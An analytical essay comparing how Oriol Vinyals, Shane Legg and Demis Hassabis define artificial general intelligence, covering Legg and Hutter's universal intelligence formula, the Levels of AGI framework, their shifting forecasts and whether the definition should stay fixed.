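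Vinyals had made a similar point about AlphaStar, which won ten of its eleven games against professionals and lost only the one in which it had to use a camera view of the map. He told Fridman that he couldn't claim the agents were superhuman, though their record might suggest it. The players "did not know what to expect", and a close look at the games showed weaknesses. AlphaStar sometimes failed to scout and could have lost to invisible units it hadn't prepared for. The same caution should apply to how someone in 2019 would have reacted to a model from 2026.

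He could reply that people also misremember things and state them confidently, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. That is a fair reply about hallucinations, as long as they aren't much more common or harder to predict than human errors. It works less well for a model that can't remember a correction, because people do learn from being corrected, even if not every time.

#### What he actually said seven years earlier

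Vinyals gave his first interview to Fridman in April 2019, about seven years before May 2026. The standard he held then was stricter than the reaction he now imagines would suggest. He wanted a network that could take on new problems without restarting its training, and learn them as fast as people do. A model could fail that test even if it was very impressive in conversation.

His standard also doesn't seem to have risen much, since he still cares most about whether a model can learn new rules and adapt to new environments. If today's models aren't yet the AGI he wants to see because they learn too little from experience, they may not meet his 2019 definition for the same reason.

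His claim about how he would have reacted could still be true. In 2019 he called GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, "very impressive", so today's models would surely have amazed him. But this shows only that they would probably have seemed like AGI to him at first, which is weaker than showing that they meet his definition.

### Do present models meet the 2019 definition?

Present models come much closer to meeting this definition than AlphaStar did. A single model can write, program and interpret images, without a separate network for each task. It can also start on many new tasks without any change to its weights. For example, it can begin playing a new card game as soon as someone writes the rules into the prompt. AlphaStar's Protoss network had no comparable way to learn to play Terran.

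It is harder to be sure that a task is new. A model may have read strategy guides for every well-known game, so playing one well could reflect what it remembers rather than how quickly it learns. AI testing in general has this problem. In the transcript of The Transcript Desk's conversation with Gemini's leaders, Vinyals calls evaluation "incredibly hard", partly because test material can leak into the training data. A fair test would use games invented after the model's training ended.

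The remaining condition is speed. In the same conversation, Noam Shazeer estimated that a language model needs about a thousand times as much data as a highly capable person to reach roughly similar abilities. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while models train on trillions. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Gemini's leaders, replied that evolution had already "pre-trained" people, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

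The disagreement matters less for Vinyals's definition than it seems to, because his Atari example already allowed for a lot of earlier experience and concerned only how much practice someone needed on a new game. The fair comparison is therefore between the number of moves a model and an experienced human player each need to become good at a game neither has seen. If the model needs 10,000 attempts and the person needs ten, the model fails, even if it finishes its attempts in a minute.

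How long a task takes to learn matters too. A simple puzzle game might take twenty minutes to learn, and a model can keep a record of everything it has tried in its context window. StarCraft takes a person months to learn well, and a model with fixed weights would have to hold months of experience in its context and notes.

By May 2026, models could do this only to a limited extent. A speaker in The Transcript Desk's conversation said there were working examples of models improving through a knowledge base, without changes to their weights, but the ability wasn't yet good enough to be an obvious choice for everyone. Another speaker hoped to see it within a year.

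Current models meet much of the 2019 definition for tasks that someone can explain in a prompt. The case is much weaker for skills that take a person months of practice, because those skills depend on learning from experience, which Vinyals thinks the models lack.

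## Vinyals compared with Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

Vinyals's remark that "in some way, AGI is here" appears to contradict two of his most senior colleagues at Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who think AGI is close but do not think it has arrived. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Legg is its chief AGI scientist. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

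### Legg's measure of intelligence

Legg began with intelligence in general. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions and reduced what they had in common to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. Legg and Hutter define the agent's intelligence as

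$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so it is small for simple environments.
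- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that $\mu$ gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves it.

A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in a single game that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else, scores $2^{-20}$, about one millionth. An agent that earns only 0.3 in one 5-bit environment scores 0.3/32, or about 0.009, nearly ten thousand times as much. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Vinyals made much the same complaint about AlphaStar's Protoss weights in 2019.

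The weights are the most disputed part of the formula. Legg and Hutter couldn't count infinitely many environments equally, so they appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance but rejects this appeal. Another problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten extra bits would make an environment count about a thousand times less, which could change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's score, and the formula is more useful for explaining what "general" means than for testing anything.

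### Minimal AGI and the levels

The formula gives a continuous scale with no threshold for AGI. Legg has since set one by comparison with people. In a December 2023 talk, *System Two Safety*, he put the minimum at the "cognitive things that people can typically do", a level he also calls minimal AGI. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he explained that a system meeting a lower threshold would still fail at things we expect of people, while many people wouldn't meet a much higher one.

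Legg would test for AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts thousands of tasks on which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may even look inside the system. If they find nothing, Legg would accept it as AGI for most practical purposes.

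Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023) with Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind. It classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes its six levels of performance, from no AI at level 0 to outperforming everyone at level 5. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are narrow systems at level 4, which requires performing at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. "Competent AGI", at level 2, is roughly the median human level that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines as AGI.

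The 2023 paper judges systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it or whether anyone has released them. It also requires a general system to be able to learn new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees too and proposed five levels of it. This seems right, because a system that can do nine-tenths of what people do is neither narrow nor fully general.

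Legg has long expected AGI around 2028, the date in the title of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In September 2026 he still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his Financial Times interview. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just declared that AGI had arrived, citing OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Legg disagreed, doubting that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

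By keeping his forecast at 50% as its deadline approached, Legg implied that progress had been about as fast as he expected. If progress had stalled, he should have lowered his estimate, because less time remained.

### Hassabis's definition and dates

Hassabis sets a much higher standard. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI is a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and stressed, "I mean all". The system should be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new kind of art, as Picasso did, and it should also have physical skill. He includes these abilities because human brains have shown them, however rarely. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain could do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

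Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about a suggestion from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI had more or less passed the point of AGI already. Hassabis answered "absolutely not". He said AGI had always had a scientific definition and shouldn't become a marketing term.

He has a point about marketing, though Google also benefits when people doubt a competitor's claim to have built AGI. His point about history is weaker. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 meant systems usable in almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book describes systems that can "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built. Neither definition requires a new theory of physics, and the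 second is very close to what Vinyals asked for in 2019.

Solving famous open problems doesn't meet Hassabis's bar by itself. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems AI solved (the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions). AI solved far more famous problems later that year, but somebody else had posed them, and Hassabis considers it much harder to come up with a breakthrough conjecture. Solving a problem and coming up with a new idea can be hard to separate, though. Évariste Galois laid the foundations of group theory to find out which polynomial equations have solutions that a formula can express. If an AI proof introduced a theory as fruitful, Hassabis would have good reason to count it as meeting his bar.

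He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915. The test has the advantage that the system couldn't have read the answer. But there is much less text from before 1911, so a failure might be due more to a shortage of data than to a lack of creativity.

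Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved a lot. In May 2025, when asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, he said just after, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz it was five to ten years away. By May he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, as Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO*. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Between January and October, the midpoint of his range moved from about mid-2033 to about spring 2029.

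Some of that change could come from the definition. Hassabis included physical skill in January, but the October reports mention only cognitive abilities. If he no longer requires AGI to control a body as well as an athlete does, it should arrive sooner. But the reports are short and may have left out physical skill.

### One imagined system under four standards

A hypothetical system can do most of the desk work a typical adult can, such as answering letters, preparing accounts and planning a conference. It has solved several open problems in mathematics, but it has never proposed a new scientific theory, and at the end of each week it loses everything it learned that week.

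| Standard | Verdict | Main reason | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals, 2019 | Partly meets it | It can start new tasks without retraining, but can't build up a skill over months | Inference: he didn't say how long a system must keep what it learns |
| Vinyals, 2026 | AGI "in some way", but not the AGI he wants | It is very capable but lacks continual learning | Inference, though close to what he said about the models of May 2026 |
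| Legg, minimal AGI | Not AGI | People typically remember what they learned last week | Follows from his rule that one failure is enough |
| Hassabis | Not AGI | It can't keep what it learns and hasn't shown that it can create a theory | The first reason follows from his definition; the second is an inference |

The imagined system would partly meet Vinyals's 2019 standard, as present models do. It could learn a card game in an afternoon and play well by the evening, but it couldn't learn a company's accounting practices over three months, because it would have to start again each week.

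Legg's verdict is the clearest, and the mathematics doesn't change it. One objection is that people can lose this kind of memory without losing their intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he could still converse and reason, and he did well on IQ tests. Legg could reply that minimal AGI is about what people can *typically* do, and that Molaison couldn't have learned a new office job either. That reply works for Legg's definition, but it suggests that lasting memory matters more for doing a person's job than for being intelligent at all.

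The second reason in Hassabis's row is an inference because his definition concerns what a system *can* do. Most people have never proposed a scientific theory either, but that doesn't prove they couldn't. To find out whether a system can, somebody would have to give it a real chance to produce one, which is the purpose of the Einstein Test.

If engineers fixed its memory so that it improved at a job as a new employee would, it would have the main thing Vinyals found missing in 2026 and would probably meet his 2019 standard. It would also meet Legg's standard if it could do all the typical cognitive tasks, not just most of them, but Hassabis would still not call it AGI.

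### Which disagreements are real

Much of the difference between Legg and Hassabis is in the wording. Legg has a second category, full AGI, for a system that can do everything human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. That is almost exactly what Hassabis means by AGI. In September 2026 the two men and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. They define AGI in their launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg can accept that definition and still make forecasts about minimal AGI, because those forecasts concern an earlier milestone. He told Fry, the podcast's host, that the people he talks to about their dates for AGI often define it differently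 from him. In some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

Vinyals's disagreement with Legg and Hassabis is also smaller than it sounds. All three say continual learning is missing, but Vinyals says AGI is here by an older standard, while Legg and Hassabis say it isn't here, partly because of that gap. They could describe the same model in the same way and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

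They disagree about timing, however. In late 2025 and early 2026, the forecasts from Legg and Hassabis were compatible. Legg expected full AGI within a decade, according to the summary of Google DeepMind's podcast episode, and Hassabis said five to ten years. By October 2026, Hassabis expected AI to meet his much higher bar by about 2028 or 2029, while Legg gave only even odds that a system would meet the lower bar, minimal AGI, by 2028. Both could be right only if full AGI follows minimal AGI very quickly.

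### Learning from experience

All three say that current models lack the ability to learn from experience. Legg told Fry that the models are not very good at learning new skills over an extended period, as people have to do when they start a job. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet solved the problem and that learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI. Their agreement is some evidence that the gap is important, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three outsiders would be, because they worked at the same laboratory for years.

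None of them thinks it is the only gap. Legg also mentioned visual reasoning, such as recognizing that a blue car is larger than a red one and looks smaller only because it is further away. Hassabis mentioned long-term planning, and thinks AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs.

The three differ more on how a model should learn. Vinyals favours written notes for a product with many users. Hassabis wants learning that "actually changes the model over time". Legg described a system that combines the two, first storing new information for retrieval and later training it into the underlying model. This is an engineering disagreement that experiments could settle.

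It also affects how researchers should test for AGI. Burnell, Legg and their co-authors list learning and memory among ten faculties that an AGI should have. They propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, against a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. If a model with a good set of notes remembered as much as those adults, it would pass the memory tests even if its weights never changed. Vinyals's approach could therefore satisfy Legg's definition, as long as the notes also helped the system improve its skills.

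### What a date adds

Legg and Hassabis have given dates, while Vinyals has mostly used phrases such as "pretty close". A 50% chance by 2028 is more useful than "pretty close" to a university planning its courses. Dates also make changes of mind visible. Hassabis's expected date moved forward by about four years during 2026, and people can ask him why.

One common way to score a forecast is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, so he will score 0.25 whether or not it arrives by then. Even though his forecast has a date, the result can't show much about his judgement by itself. It is more useful for comparing him with others. Someone who gave a 10% chance would score 0.81 if AGI arrived and 0.01 if it didn't.

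Hassabis's forecasts are weak in a different way, because he counts in years from the present, and a forecast of "three to five years" repeated every year would never come due. So far his range has shortened much faster than time has passed, so he isn't doing that, but his forecasts will be easier to judge if he names a calendar year and keeps to it.

People also have to agree on what would count as AGI. Legg ties his date to a specific two-stage test. If Vinyals had predicted AGI by 2028 without saying which of his standards he meant, people could argue in 2029 about whether he was right.

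### Should the definition stay fixed?

Legg and Hutter made a good case for a fixed definition in 2007, using randomness as an example. Suppose mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests. Somebody could then build a sequence with a regular pattern that passes every test, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter preferred to define the concept as cleanly as possible and keep improving the tests. Defining AGI by a list of benchmarks could cause the same problem, because a developer could train a model to do well on the list and little else.

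A fixed definition also stops companies from lowering the bar to announce a success, and sceptics from raising it every time a model passes.

The best argument for making the definition more demanding over time is that people write definitions before they know which abilities go together. In 2019, people could naturally assume that a machine able to solve open mathematical problems would also remember what it did last week, so Vinyals had no obvious reason to list lasting memory as a separate condition. Models can now have one ability without the other, so adding memory to the definition states an assumption people had already made. AGI is also a research goal, and a goal that researchers have already reached no longer helps them decide what to work on.

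Morris, Legg and their co-authors want a stable definition of AGI, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they were willing to revise theirs if researchers learned to measure how a model works internally.

A fixed definition is better for forecasts, since nobody can score a prediction whose meaning changes before the deadline. A rising definition is reasonable for research goals if people say when and why they raised it. A set of levels allows both, because researchers can aim for the next level without renaming the ones they have passed. *Levels of AGI* already classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", its lowest level of general AI, so even then someone could have said that AGI was in some sense here. Vinyals's 2026 statement would have been much easier to check if he had said which level he meant.
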